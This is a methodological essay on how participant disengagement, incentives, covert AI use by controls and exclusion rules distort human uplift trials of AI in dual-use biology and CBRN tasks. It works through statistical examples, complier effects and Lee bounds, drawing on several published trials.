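Researchers cannot recruit terrorists for a trial, so, as Paskov and colleagues report, they use students, professionals or subject experts, whose motivations, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of real attackers. The practitioners therefore think the result depends on how well the incentives and task framing reproduce the behavior of interest.

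Researchers sometimes make this mismatch larger or smaller when they recruit. Hong and colleagues required people to be available for all eight weeks, which probably favoured committed participants, and more than four in five were undergraduates. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that some researchers choose a more select group because its members are less likely to drop out, even though this makes the sample smaller or less representative. Choosing persistent people may bring the sample closer to the target in a trial about determined attackers, but it moves the sample further away in a trial about casual ones.

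McCaslin and colleagues base their guidance on uplift trials partly on interviews with people who have run them. Because the attackers of concern are often highly motivated and persistent, they recommend using pay to motivate participants to a similar degree. They suggest an hourly rate suited to participants' skills, plus bonuses for reaching particular milestones. This fits the experiments with school pupils, in which paying for correct answers kept some of them working to the end of a test.

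A bonus has to be large enough to motivate participants. In another hypothetical example, McCaslin and colleagues describe experts who earn $200 an hour for an eight-hour test and up to $200 extra for a high score. An expert who made no effort would still earn $1,600 and lose at most $200. Under the standard, researchers should report such details, including how they motivated participants and any sign of poor motivation. The standard covers people whose scores are the baseline for an AI model. If they don't try, the baseline is too low and the model looks more dangerous than it is.

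Paying for final success can also create differential disengagement. Suppose the bonus is $1,000 and participants correctly expect to succeed 10% of the time without AI and 25% of the time with it. The bonus is then worth an average of $100 to a control participant and $250 to a participant with AI, so the AI arm has more reason to keep trying. Bonuses for early milestones that most people in both arms can reach would reduce this difference, but they would motivate participants less during the hardest part of the task. An attendance bonus treats the arms equally, but it rewards people for showing up whether or not they work.

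### Bonuses and secret AI use

A control participant who wants a bonus may also use AI to get it. McCaslin and colleagues warn that performance bonuses can tempt participants to break the rules, and that controls can use commercial AI tools after hours. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted this with a drug trial, where the control group probably could not get the drug. Paskov and colleagues say that stronger incentives make participants more like real attackers but also give controls more reason to cheat. Secret AI use may be less of a problem when participants have little reason to do well.

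Secret AI use shrinks the measured gap in the same way as disengagement. If a share c of engaged controls use AI and do as well as the AI arm, the gap shrinks by a further factor of 1 − c:

measured gap = (1 − d)(1 − c)(p₁ − p₀)

The table applies this to the first example, in which AI raises engaged participants' success rate from 10% to 25%. It assumes that a bonus cuts disengagement from 30% to 10% in both arms.

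| | Without AI | With AI | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 7% | 17.5% | 10.5 points | 2.5 |
| Bonus, nobody cheats | 9% | 22.5% | 13.5 points | 2.5 |
| Bonus, 20% of engaged controls use AI | 11.7% | 22.5% | 10.8 points | 1.9 |

When some controls cheat by using AI, the bonus barely changes the gap and lowers the ratio, which disengagement alone did not affect. If more than about 22% of engaged controls used AI, the gap would be smaller with the bonus than without it. The bonus also makes the problem harder to detect, because more controls succeed and appear to work hard.

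Several practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they prefer rewarding participants for following the rules to relying on monitoring alone. A researcher could, for example, pay part of the bonus for keeping to the assigned arm's conditions. The practitioners also suggested lending participants restricted laptops and blocking AI sites on the network. Hong and colleagues did both, and prohibited participants from studying the tasks between sessions. Four of the 76 controls later reported occasional AI use, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion. If only those four used AI, they diluted the measured effect slightly at most, but people who broke the rules have a reason not to admit it, particularly if they think their pay depends on it.

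## Detecting disengaged participants in uplift trials

The formulas for dilution and differential disengagement use the share of disengaged participants in each arm, which few published trials report. Testing specialists would estimate this share from response times, but that works poorly in uplift trials because the tasks are few, long and often too hard, and people with AI can answer quickly and well.

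### Few tasks, long hours and scores near zero

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices working with and without AI on biology problems that could matter for misuse. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models, or SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Ten of the 57 participants had mostly non-scientific backgrounds and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between questions with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long coding or design task, either with or without AI. Everyone could search the web, and those working with AI could also use several leading models of mid-2025.

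For someone who does a single task, response time effort (RTE) can only be 0 or 1. The time threshold that separates effort from disengagement is also hard to set, because most methods need a chart of many people's times on the same item. In this study, at most two people worked on each written question and about 15 on each coding task.

The 10% rule, which sets the threshold at a tenth of the average time, doesn't help either. The longest task allowed 13 hours. If participants used all 13 on average, the threshold would be 78 minutes, and someone who gave up after 90 minutes would count as trying. A threshold of a few seconds would flag nobody.

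When almost everyone scores low, researchers also lose the usual way to confirm that fast answers are guesses, which is to check that slower answers are right much more often. In the virology questions that Zhang and colleagues used, a participant had to tick every true statement in a list and no others, so random ticking would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 32 with five. Controls had up to 90 minutes for each question and were right 5% of the time. On one of the coding tasks, nobody in either arm scored at all. Hong and colleagues had the same difficulty in their laboratory trial.

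Partial credit recovers some of the lost information. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many ticks a participant would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. Someone ticking at random gets 2.5 out of five statements wrong on average, so a participant who is consistently only one tick away has probably thought about the questions, even if she never gets one completely right.

### When the fastest answer is a good one

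A participant with AI can paste in the question and submit the model's reply within a minute, and that reply may be better than the answer she would have written herself. On the molecular biology questions, the best model working alone was right 49% of the time, while novices with AI were right 25% of the time. Someone who copied that model's answers without reading them would have outscored the average participant who worked for an hour.

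Suppose a question takes at least two minutes to read and researchers discard all faster answers. Each arm has 100 people, ten of whom click without reading and get it wrong. In the control arm, 10% of the other 90 get it right. In the AI arm, 30 people paste the question into the AI and submit its reply, which is right half the time. The other 60 work with the AI for an hour and are right a quarter of the time.

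| | Without AI | With AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9% | 30% | 21 points |
| Without the ten clickers in each arm | 10% | 33% | 23 points |
| Without all answers under two minutes | 10% | 25% | 15 points |

The threshold removes 40 people from the AI arm and 10 from the control arm. The filtered result is further from the 23 points the researchers wanted than the unfiltered result is. If the pasted answers had mostly been wrong, the threshold would have made AI look more helpful than it was. A separate threshold for the AI arm wouldn't solve the problem, because pasting and random clicking both take less than a minute.

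Whether participants who paste the AI's answers count as disengaged depends on what the trial is meant to measure. They make little effort, but copying is a realistic way for a novice to get a correct answer, so a trial measuring how many novices can get the answer should count it, while one measuring whether AI helps people understand biology should not. Researchers can leave the choice open by counting copied answers separately, which they can identify by comparing each submitted answer with the reply in the participant's AI log. Zhang and colleagues, who had such logs, report that 81% of assisted novices asked the AI for a direct answer at some point and 83% tried to check its output, so most were probably doing more than copying.

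### What the biology study can reveal about effort

Zhang and colleagues designed their records to track how participants' answers developed, not to measure effort, but some of the records could still indicate how much effort participants made.

The checkpoints are the most useful evidence of engagement. Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best guess and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. Everyone also kept notes in an online document. If a participant's answer changes as her notes grow, she is working. If her answer and confidence stay the same for an hour, she may be idle, stuck or satisfied. High confidence would suggest she is satisfied, while pages of notes on failed searches would suggest she is stuck.

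Controls' scores barely changed between checkpoints, while the AI arm's scores rose on most sets of questions. Controls may have been trying without making progress, or some may have given up. Participants' notes might have shown which, but they were submitted as PDFs, which don't show when each line was written. The study's software logged participants' AI queries, but Zhang and colleagues describe no similar log of web searches. The record of work is therefore fuller for the AI arm, and a control who searched hard but wrote little down would appear disengaged.

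The stopping rule makes low effort hard to detect. Participants could stop when time ran out or when they judged that they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. This spares people from continuing with a hopeless question, but someone who has spent half an hour not trying has also made no progress and may stop.

For each of its ten tasks, the study charts each arm's working times and how long participants thought they would have taken in the other arm. The text gives no averages for these times and does not use them to judge effort. Participants ran their own timers and paused them for breaks, so the recorded times depend on how carefully they did so. Even exact times would be hard to interpret, since a control participant who stops after 40 minutes has probably given up, while a participant with AI may have finished.

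We can infer something about participants' motives from their pay, but not what they did. Coders earned $50 an hour and the others $28. Most of the people answering written questions were on-site staff who got no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues say this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little to gain from answering correctly. Hourly pay can also reward people for staying at their desks, so long hours are weak evidence of hard work. But on-site staff may care what their employer thinks of them.

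The length of written answers is a misleading sign of effort in uplift trials, though longer answers might suggest more effort on a school essay test. Answers averaged 92 words in the AI arm and 41 in the control arm, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that the longer answers often contained text written by the models. A rule that discarded very short answers would mostly remove control participants.

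Low effort could help explain why models alone often beat novices using them, but participants may also have rejected correct answers, asked vague questions or chosen a weaker model. Some practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues that participants in the AI arm often use the system less than researchers expect. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher, so a careful participant who argues with the model may score lower than a lazy one who copies it. Testing specialists often validate a measure of effort by showing that it predicts scores, but that check fails in the AI arm.

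### Giving up after losing access to AI

Ten people alternated between arms, so each person's work with AI can be compared with their own work without it. This makes careless people equally common in both arms, but the same person may try less hard when they have just lost the AI. One control participant wrote after a question that it would have been "way easier with an LLM".

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people recruited online were given 15 fraction problems for a fixed $2.60. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems. The assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group skipped 20% and solved 57%, while the control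 group skipped 11% and solved 74%.

If novices in the biology study reacted the same way, they would have tried less hard on the questions they answered without AI, and the measured uplift would be too large. The evidence for this is modest, because the fraction experiment took about 13 minutes, and in a second experiment with 667 people the difference in skipping was smaller (10% versus 7%) and not statistically significant.

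Skipping partly reflects ability, because people skip questions they can't do, as students do in PISA. Liu and colleagues treat it as a measure of motivation "independent of ability" because wrong answers carry no penalty, which goes too far.

### A cutoff that removed a quarter of the controls

The first fraction experiment also shows how a reasonable filter can distort a trial. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions. The rule was the same for both groups, but people in the AI group could get three right by asking the AI for the answers.

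| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded in the first experiment | 6 of 191 (3%) | 43 of 163 (26%) |
| Excluded in the second experiment | 41 of 349 (12%) | 41 of 318 (13%) |

The filter in the first experiment removed weak or unwilling controls but kept most of the similar people in the AI group. So the remaining controls would have done better than the AI group on the last three problems even if AI had no effect on anyone.

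Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and changed the design of their second experiment. Everyone first attempted three easy problems without AI, and the researchers excluded people who got none right or failed the attention check. The two groups' exclusion rates were then almost equal, and the gap in problems solved at the end fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The new filter may not explain the whole fall, because the researchers also gave controls a sidebar with worked solutions to the three easy problems, so that both groups lost an aid at the end.

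The second filter worked because participants attempted the three problems before anyone had AI. The computer had already assigned them to groups, but everyone's experience had been the same until then, so the assignment couldn't affect who passed.

### Checks before anyone has AI

Researchers can measure effort with a short test that everyone takes without AI before random assignment. The response-time methods from educational testing work well for this. The test can have 30 or 40 moderately difficult items that each take less than a minute, with response-time thresholds set using data from an earlier group of test takers. Someone who clicks through a quarter of the items in two seconds each is a poor candidate for an eight-week trial.

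The gain depends on how many disengaged people the test screens out. In the earlier example of dilution, 30% of participants disengaged and the measured gap was 10.5 points instead of 15. If the test screens out half of the people who would disengage and nobody else, 18% of the remaining participants disengage, and the measured gap rises to 12.4 points. Wrongly excluding volunteers shrinks the sample but doesn't favour either arm, because volunteers haven't been assigned to arms yet.

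A short test can't show who will lose interest in week six, but a trial period may do better, especially if it resembles the real work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest teaching both arms to use AI tools so that the arms don't differ in training. If the training runs over two or three sessions before assignment, researchers can randomize only the people who attend all of them. They could also include a dull exercise and see who finishes it.

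People who confirm that they are available for a study may still drop out. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of AI models that adapt to their users, participants confirmed in advance that they could attend sessions of 20 to 35 minutes on five consecutive days, and they earned a $4 bonus for completing all five. Of the 1,107 who finished the first session, 108 did not finish the last.

### Signals during the work

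Researchers need to supplement checks before assignment with records of what participants do afterwards. AI can change any of these records without changing anyone's effort, so a signal is useful only if researchers can keep its meaning the same in both arms. The table lists the main candidates and how each can mislead.

| Signal | Why it may differ between arms when effort does not |
|---|---|
| Attending sessions | People who finish early with AI may see no reason to come back |
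| Time at work | AI shortens the work, and waiting for a reply looks like idling |
| Starting each stage | AI may supply the first step |
| Trying again after a failure | Fewer people with AI fail, and those who do may be the weakest |
| Ratings of effort and workload | The same effort may feel lighter with AI |

Time at work is easier to compare if researchers also consider whether the person finished. A participant who leaves after an hour may be quick if her answer is complete, but if it is half finished and four hours remain, she has stopped trying or decided that trying is pointless, whichever arm she is in. Researchers can measure idle time by counting long stretches without typing, searching, handling equipment or waiting for an AI reply. Waiting should not count as idle time because some AI tools take many minutes to write a report. Participants in the biology study used one of these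 tools, Deep Research, on 37.5% of the tasks they did with AI.

Starting a stage should require no skill. If a participant counts as starting only after requesting the correct materials, people with good advice will look more willing to try. Opening the instructions or requesting any materials is a fairer measure. Participants must also be able to attempt every stage. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends dividing a protocol into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Otherwise, controls who fail the first stage never reach the second, and researchers can't tell whether they would have tried it.

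Trying again after a failure is the closest thing to a direct measure of persistence. In that pilot, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory without laboratory experience spent three days trying to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had AI and five had only the internet. Four controls and two people with AI failed on their first attempt, and all six tried again. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since even if people gave up after a failure almost 40% of the time, all six would still try again about one time in 20. An expert also offered help to anyone who was stuck, which would have encouraged some people to continue.

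Comparing only the people who failed breaks the balance that randomization created. If AI helps borderline participants pass, those who still fail with AI will be weaker on average than the controls who fail, and may give up sooner for that reason. Researchers can reduce this problem by including at least one stage that nearly everyone fails at first, with or without AI, and comparing what people do next.

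Workload questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index ask people to rate mental demand, effort and frustration separately. Researchers need separate answers because AI can make a task feel easier but more frustrating. In the biology study, controls mostly rated the tasks as very difficult and the AI arm rated them as easier, but the AI arm expressed frustration more often in written comments, by an estimated 39 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI takes over tedious work but also produces long, confusing text and sometimes fails. A rating of difficulty or frustration therefore reflects the tool as much as the person. Asking how hard participants worked is a more direct measure of effort, though such self-ratings were unreliable even in school tests, where everyone had the same tools.

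Observers can record things that software misses, such as a participant chatting for 20 minutes beside an unused machine. The Los Alamos researchers recommend having several observers take notes independently and record what participants do instead of guessing what they think or feel. Two observers can agree that someone left the bench for 25 minutes with the protocol unfinished, but whether that person "seemed bored" may depend on what an observer expects of people without AI. McCaslin and colleagues suggest lending participants devices with monitoring software, mainly to catch rule-breaking, and the same records could show how long people worked.

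### What published trials recorded

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, describes the largest of the recent trials but reports very little about effort. In the trial, 527 volunteers wrote plans for simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The first day's session lasted six hours. Each facilitator looked after five to 15 people, checked in with them during the day and checked at the end that each plan was complete.

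Check-ins like these probably made people try harder, but the final review can hide a lack of effort, because a participant who has idled all afternoon can fill the gaps at the end. A participant with AI can do this with one request, while a control participant has to write the missing parts herself.

The paper calls the 527 participants "usable" but does not report how many in each group were unusable. In the radiological part of the study, the only part where the researchers found an increase large enough to meet their criteria, 35 people had the AI model from the start and 85 began without it, in groups of 43 and 42. The AI group may be smaller because of how the researchers assigned people. But if some of its members left or failed the review, the remaining 35 might have been more motivated. A count of how many people started in each group would show whether the AI group was smaller from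 the beginning.

| Trial | Task | Evidence about effort |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems, up to 13 hours | Guesses and confidence every 30 minutes, notes, charts of time by arm |
| Amazon and Nemesys Insights | Written plans, six-hour session | Check-ins and a completeness review, no measure by arm |
| Los Alamos pilot | Laboratory work, three days | Result of each day, second attempts |
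| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work, eight weeks | Attendance, steps reached, ratings of effort and frustration |
| Liu and colleagues | Fractions, about 15 minutes | Attention check, unaided pretest, skipped problems |

Among the laboratory and biology trials, Hong and colleagues collected the most complete evidence on engagement, partly because a long trial with scheduled sessions automatically produces attendance records. Zhang and colleagues collected enough data to look for disengagement but report no analysis of it and no exclusions for low effort. Of the trials in the table, only the fraction experiments tested people without AI to exclude some of them before the main task.

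Online experiments about AI tend to report drop-out more carefully. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) compared people who saw different warnings before talking to a persuasive chatbot. In its second study, 144 of 1,555 recruits failed preregistered attention and bot checks, and 60 left during the questions before the treatment. Another 135 left after random assignment. The paper reports this last loss by group, as 7.9% of controls, 10.3% of those who saw a general warning and 11.6% of those who saw a specific one. Repeating the main analysis without the specific-warning group gave nearly the same result. Laboratory trials could publish the same kinds of figures with little extra work.

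### Choosing cutoffs without seeing the results

Every signal needs a cutoff, such as the number of missed sessions or idle hours that counts as disengaged. Researchers who choose it after seeing the results can pick one that gives the answer they hoped for, perhaps without realising it. Suppose AI has no effect and an analyst tries five cutoffs. If the five results were independent, the chance of at least one being statistically significant would be 23%, instead of the usual 5%. In practice, most participants pass all five cutoffs, so the results are correlated and the chance is lower, but still above 5%.

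The simplest protection is to fix the cutoff before the trial, using pilot data or the purpose of the trial, and to publish it. McCaslin and colleagues point evaluators to public registries where economists and psychologists record their analysis plans in advance. But a cutoff chosen this way can be badly wrong. If researchers treat four idle hours a week as disengagement, and the equipment needs to run unattended for five, they will flag everyone who uses it properly.

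Alternatively, researchers can set the cutoff after collecting the data, using both arms pooled together with the arm labels and results hidden. Someone outside the main analysis can prepare the file, and would have to remove anything that reveals a participant's arm, including AI logs and notes that mention a chatbot.

Pooling data from both arms can make engaged participants look disengaged when AI affects the signal. Suppose that people typically finish a task in ten minutes with AI and in an hour without it. The pooled times would have two peaks, and methods that look for a gap between rapid guesses and real attempts would put the threshold at around 25 minutes. A researcher who didn't know the arms would conclude that about half of the participants had not tried, and would remove nearly the whole AI arm. Only signals that AI doesn't affect are safe to pool, and the safest are those recorded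 before assignment.

Blinding analysts to the trial arms also doesn't help when a sign of disengagement means different things in each arm. In the first fraction experiment, the cutoff of three solved problems would have removed 3% of one group and 26% of the other even if a blinded analyst had chosen it. Researchers therefore need to compare the share of participants flagged in each arm after unblinding, and to decide beforehand what they will do if the shares differ.

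In a small trial, this comparison can miss an important difference. If 20% of controls and 10% of the AI arm are disengaged, a trial with 50 people in each arm has about a 29% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Yet if half of engaged participants succeed whether or not they have AI, as in the earlier example, that difference alone creates a 5-point uplift. Reporting the two flagged shares is therefore more informative than reporting that they "did not differ significantly."

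## Adjusting for disengagement without undoing randomization

If researchers drop the participants flagged as having stopped trying and compare the rest, a benefit can look like a harm. AI access can change which people stop trying, so the people left in the two arms may be quite different.

Suppose each arm has 50 strong people and 50 weak ones. Strong people always stay to the end, and 60% of them succeed. Weak people succeed 20% of the time if they stay and never if they quit. AI doesn't help anyone do the task, but it reduces the number of weak people who quit from 40 to zero.

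| | Without AI | With AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong people who stay | 50, of whom 30 succeed | 50, of whom 30 succeed | |
| Weak people who stay | 10, of whom 2 succeed | 50, of whom 10 succeed | |
| Weak people who quit | 40, none succeed | 0 | |
| Success rate, everyone as randomized | 32% | 40% | +8 points |
| Success rate, only those who stay | 53% | 40% | −13 points |

The 8-point gain is the true effect of offering AI to these people. It comes entirely from persistence, since AI adds nothing for those who would have stayed anyway. The 13-point loss reflects who stays rather than any effect of AI, because five in six of the controls who stay are strong, compared with half of the AI arm.

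### Why the people who stay are not comparable

Statisticians call staying to the end a post-treatment variable, because the treatment could have changed it. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, derive the error that comes from selecting people on such a variable. In simplified form, their result is

measured gap = true effect + γ × (u₁ − u₀)

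Here u is a trait that affects the outcome, such as skill, and γ is how much it raises the outcome. u₁ and u₀ are the trait's averages among the people kept in the AI and control arms. In the example, u is 1 for strong people and 0 for weak ones, and γ is 40 percentage points. Since u₁ is 0.50 and u₀ is 0.83, the measured gap is 0 + 40 × (0.50 − 0.83), or −13 points.

Random assignment makes u₁ and u₀ equal on average for whole arms, so the error disappears if researchers keep everyone in the analysis. If they keep only the people who stayed, they usually can't calculate the error, because u may be something they never measured, such as patience. The error can go in either direction and be of any size, and recruiting more people does not shrink it.

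Montgomery and colleagues also checked how often researchers make this mistake. Of 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 35 selected on or controlled for a variable that the treatment might have changed. About a quarter of the 75 dropped participants based on such a variable. These counts don't show how many results were wrong, because the treatment may not have changed the variable much. But in nine of the articles, the researchers' own analysis showed that it had.

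Survey researchers often drop people who fail a manipulation check, a question asked after the treatment to see whether participants noticed or understood it. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) shows that this can cause serious bias. An uplift trial makes the same mistake if it drops members of the AI arm who never opened the AI. It cannot drop the controls who would not have opened it either, so only the AI arm loses the people least willing to use the AI.

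The problem can also arise even if researchers drop no one, when an outcome exists only for those who finish. Coppock (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers emailed election officials under names that sounded Latino or white. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of those with white names. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were. If officials who answer only white people write curt replies, they lower the average friendliness towards white names but not Latino names, so the comparison hides some of the discrimination.

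If participants who give up never submit a written plan, researchers can't measure the quality of their plans. They can avoid this problem by choosing an outcome that everyone has, such as whether a person submitted a plan above a set standard.

### The attendance rule in the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory trial shows how much an exclusion rule matters. They ran it from June 26 to August 22, 2025, and randomly assigned novices to arms separately for the morning and afternoon sessions. Participants could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had worked.

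The per-protocol analysis required participants to be engaged and to complete the programme. The definition of engagement was lenient, requiring only one recorded web search, AI query or training event during the whole study. Completing the programme meant either attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions, for at least 90% of each, or succeeding at all five tasks. A participant who searched the web once in June and then attended eight weeks of sessions without doing any work would have met both conditions.

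Admitting people to the per-protocol group because they succeeded at all five tasks is risky, since it selects on the outcome. If two participants left in week five, the analysis would keep one who had completed every task and drop one who had failed them all. This criterion made no difference here, because all 128 people in the group qualified by attendance.

The 25 people excluded from the per-protocol group had done a lot of work. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, and those in the per-protocol group attended 38.9, so the excluded people must have averaged between 24 and 30. The table gives the number who succeeded at growing cells. The last row is the difference between the two rows above it.

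| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone as randomized | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 13.6 points |
| Met the attendance rule | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 17.2 points |
| Did not meet it | 2 of 12 (17%) | 2 of 13 (15%) | −1 point |

The excluded participants did about equally badly in both arms, so there was no reversal like the one in the opening example. The exclusions also didn't make the arms less alike on baseline measures. On a 30-point scale of biology experience, controls averaged 4.4 and the AI arm 5.0 before exclusions, and 4.3 and 4.6 after.

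A committee of three outsiders who did not know which arm each participant was in decided who met the rule. Such blinding would not have prevented the error in the opening example, however.

Even if similar numbers of people leave each group, the kinds of people who leave can differ. The 12 controls might have left because they were discouraged, and the 13 people with AI because they were bored. If so, the two groups of 64 would differ in ways that a biology questionnaire doesn't measure.

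Hong and colleagues also selected on a post-treatment variable, though less obviously, when they tested whether AI gave more help to people with stronger reasoning skills. They measured reasoning with a pattern-puzzle test at the end of the study, which only 127 participants took. By then, eight weeks with or without AI could have affected how tired or willing participants were, and the puzzles were themselves a low-stakes test. The two arms had similar average scores (115.5 and 114.4), so the bias is probably small. Giving the test in June would have avoided this problem.

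### Using what researchers know before assignment

Screening volunteers before random assignment avoids the bias from post-treatment variables, but it changes the estimand to the effect of offering AI to people who pass the screen. In the opening example, suppose a trial period identified and excluded the 40 in every 100 volunteers who are weak and would quit without AI. Each arm would then have 60 people, 32 of whom would succeed, and the measured effect would be zero. That is correct for people who would persist anyway, but it misses the 8-point gain in a population that includes people who give up easily.

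Asking people about effort before the treatment avoids post-treatment bias, but the questions may prime them to react differently to the treatment. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off. For example, a volunteer who has just promised to work hard may persist longer without AI than she otherwise would. The comparison stays fair because both arms are asked, but it applies to people who have made such a promise. Response times on a short test are less likely to have this effect, because participants rarely notice that they are being timed.

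Researchers can instead keep everyone and use the earlier measure to adjust the results. The simplest method is to regress the outcome on the arm and on each person's effort score. This still estimates the effect of offering AI to everyone, and the only important requirement is that the score was measured before assignment. The adjustment makes the estimate more precise by removing differences between people that have nothing to do with AI. If the effort score has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, the variance of the estimate falls by a quarter, as much as it would from recruiting a third more people. The correlation will usually be lower when the outcome is only success or failure.

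Such an adjustment narrows the margin of error but can't undo the dilution of the effect by disengaged participants. Researchers could test whether AI helps people with high effort scores more than others, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts the sample needed for such a test at about four times the sample for the main effect.

Some analysts use the earlier measures to adjust a comparison of the people who stay. If the researchers in the opening example had recorded each participant's skill, they could have compared strong stayers across arms (60% in both) and weak stayers across arms (20% in both), and correctly found that AI adds nothing for people who keep trying. But this works only if the earlier measures capture everything that affects both quitting and success. Two people with the same skill may differ in patience, and the more patient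 one may be more likely both to stay and to succeed. Montgomery and colleagues consider this assumption often implausible.

### The effect on people who use the AI

Random assignment decides who is offered AI, but not who uses it. Some members of the AI arm may never open it, and some controls may use it secretly. Compliers are people who use AI if they are assigned to it and don't use it otherwise. Researchers can estimate the effect on them, the complier average causal effect, without identifying them:

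complier effect = (success rate in AI arm − success rate in control arm) / (share using AI in AI arm − share using AI in control arm)

The method treats random assignment as an instrumental variable, which changes whether people use AI but affects the outcome in no other way. In the earlier example, 30% of each arm is disengaged, and the success rates are 7% in the control arm and 17.5% in the AI arm. If everyone in the AI arm except the disengaged uses the AI, usage is 70%. The complier effect is then 10.5 / 0.70, or 15 points, which is the gap among the people who tried. The calculation doesn't require identifying the disengaged controls, because randomization gives both arms about the same share of disengaged people.

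The calculation fails if assignment affects people who would never use the AI. The guidelines on AI evaluation trials warn of resentful demoralization, in which controls who know they are missing out make less effort. If that happens to controls who wouldn't have opened the AI anyway, the formula wrongly attributes their failures to the lack of AI. The calculation also fails if disengaged people open the AI and paste in its answers, because they then count as users. The complier effect also includes any gain from persistence. In the opening example, everyone in the AI arm uses AI, so the complier effect is the full 8 points.

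In the Active Site trial, 75 of the 77 people in the AI arm used AI, according to the logs, and the other two withdrew within 48 hours. Four of the 76 controls admitted to using AI. The complier effect for growing cells is therefore 13.6 / (0.974 − 0.053), or 14.7 points. If the seven controls who didn't answer the question had all used AI, the effect would be 16.4 points. Both figures are close to the intention-to-treat result of 13.6 points because almost everyone used the tools they were given.

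The formula works only if researchers define use loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of defining compliance as using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks. If half of the AI arm and no controls had met such a standard, the estimated complier effect would have been 27 points, because the formula would have attributed all of the light users' gains to the heavy users. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that heavier users did better at growing cells, so this would have been a serious exaggeration.

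### People who would keep trying either way

Neither of these methods estimates how much AI helps someone who would keep trying with or without it, which is the quantity that matters most for a determined attacker. Statisticians define this quantity using principal strata, in which people are grouped by what they would do in each arm.

| Group | With AI | Without AI | Number per 100 in the opening example |
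|---|---|---|---|
| Persisters | Stay | Stay | 60 |
| Kept by AI | Stay | Quit | 40 |
| Driven away by AI | Quit | Stay | 0 |
| Leavers | Quit | Quit | 0 |

Random assignment spreads these groups evenly between the arms, because a person belongs to the same group whichever arm she ends up in. Comparing persisters with AI to persisters without it is therefore fair, but researchers can't observe who the persisters are. Someone who stays in the AI arm might be a persister or a person who would have quit without AI.

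Researchers can still calculate the highest and lowest effects on persisters that fit the data. Zhang and Rubin published such bounds in 2003 and Lee in 2009, and Aronow and colleagues extended them to trials with more than two arms. Lee's method assumes that AI affects staying in only one direction. If AI keeps some people and drives nobody away, everyone who stays in the control arm is a persister. In the opening example, these are 60 people, 53% of whom succeed. The 100 people who stay in the AI arm must include 60 persisters and 40 others.

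If the 40 others all failed, the 60 persisters include all 40 successes, and their success rate with AI is 67%, the highest possible. If the 40 others were the ones who succeeded, the persisters' rate is 0%, the lowest possible. The effect of AI on persisters is therefore between −53 and +13 points. This range includes the true value of zero but is too wide to be of much use.

Measurements taken before assignment can narrow the range. If the researchers know who is strong, they can see that all the strong people in both arms stay, and that they succeed equally often with and without AI. That leaves uncertainty only about the 10 weak persisters per arm. Anywhere from none to all of them might have succeeded with AI, compared with 20% without it. Averaged over all 60 persisters per arm, the effect is between −3 and +13 percentage points.

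In the Active Site trial, 84.2% of controls and 83.1% of the AI arm met the attendance rule. Lee's method here assumes that anyone who would meet the rule with AI would also meet it without AI. Under that assumption, just over 1% of the 64 controls who met the rule, less than one person, would not have met it with AI. Among persisters, who would meet the rule in either arm, the effect of AI on success at growing cells is between 16.4 and 17.7 points, so the per-protocol estimate of 17.2 hardly depends on who left.

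That precision depends on assuming that AI affects whether people stay in only one direction. If AI could keep some people and drive others away, the range would be −3 to +45 points. Either end would require that everyone who left did so because of their arm and would have stayed in the other. That is hard to believe of people who left because they fell ill or found a job, but the data can't rule it out.

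The Lee bounds don't account for chance variation. The 95% confidence interval for the per-protocol gap runs from 1.5 to 31.8 points, far wider than the range between the bounds. The bounds also describe everyone who would attend at least 35 sessions, including those who wouldn't work hard.

### Dropping answers instead of people

When a task consists of many short questions, researchers can use effort-moderated scoring, which ignores rapid guesses but keeps every participant in both arms. The estimand is then the difference between the arms if everyone had tried on every question. This scoring still selects on something that AI could have changed, because AI could affect which questions each participant guesses on and therefore which answers are scored.

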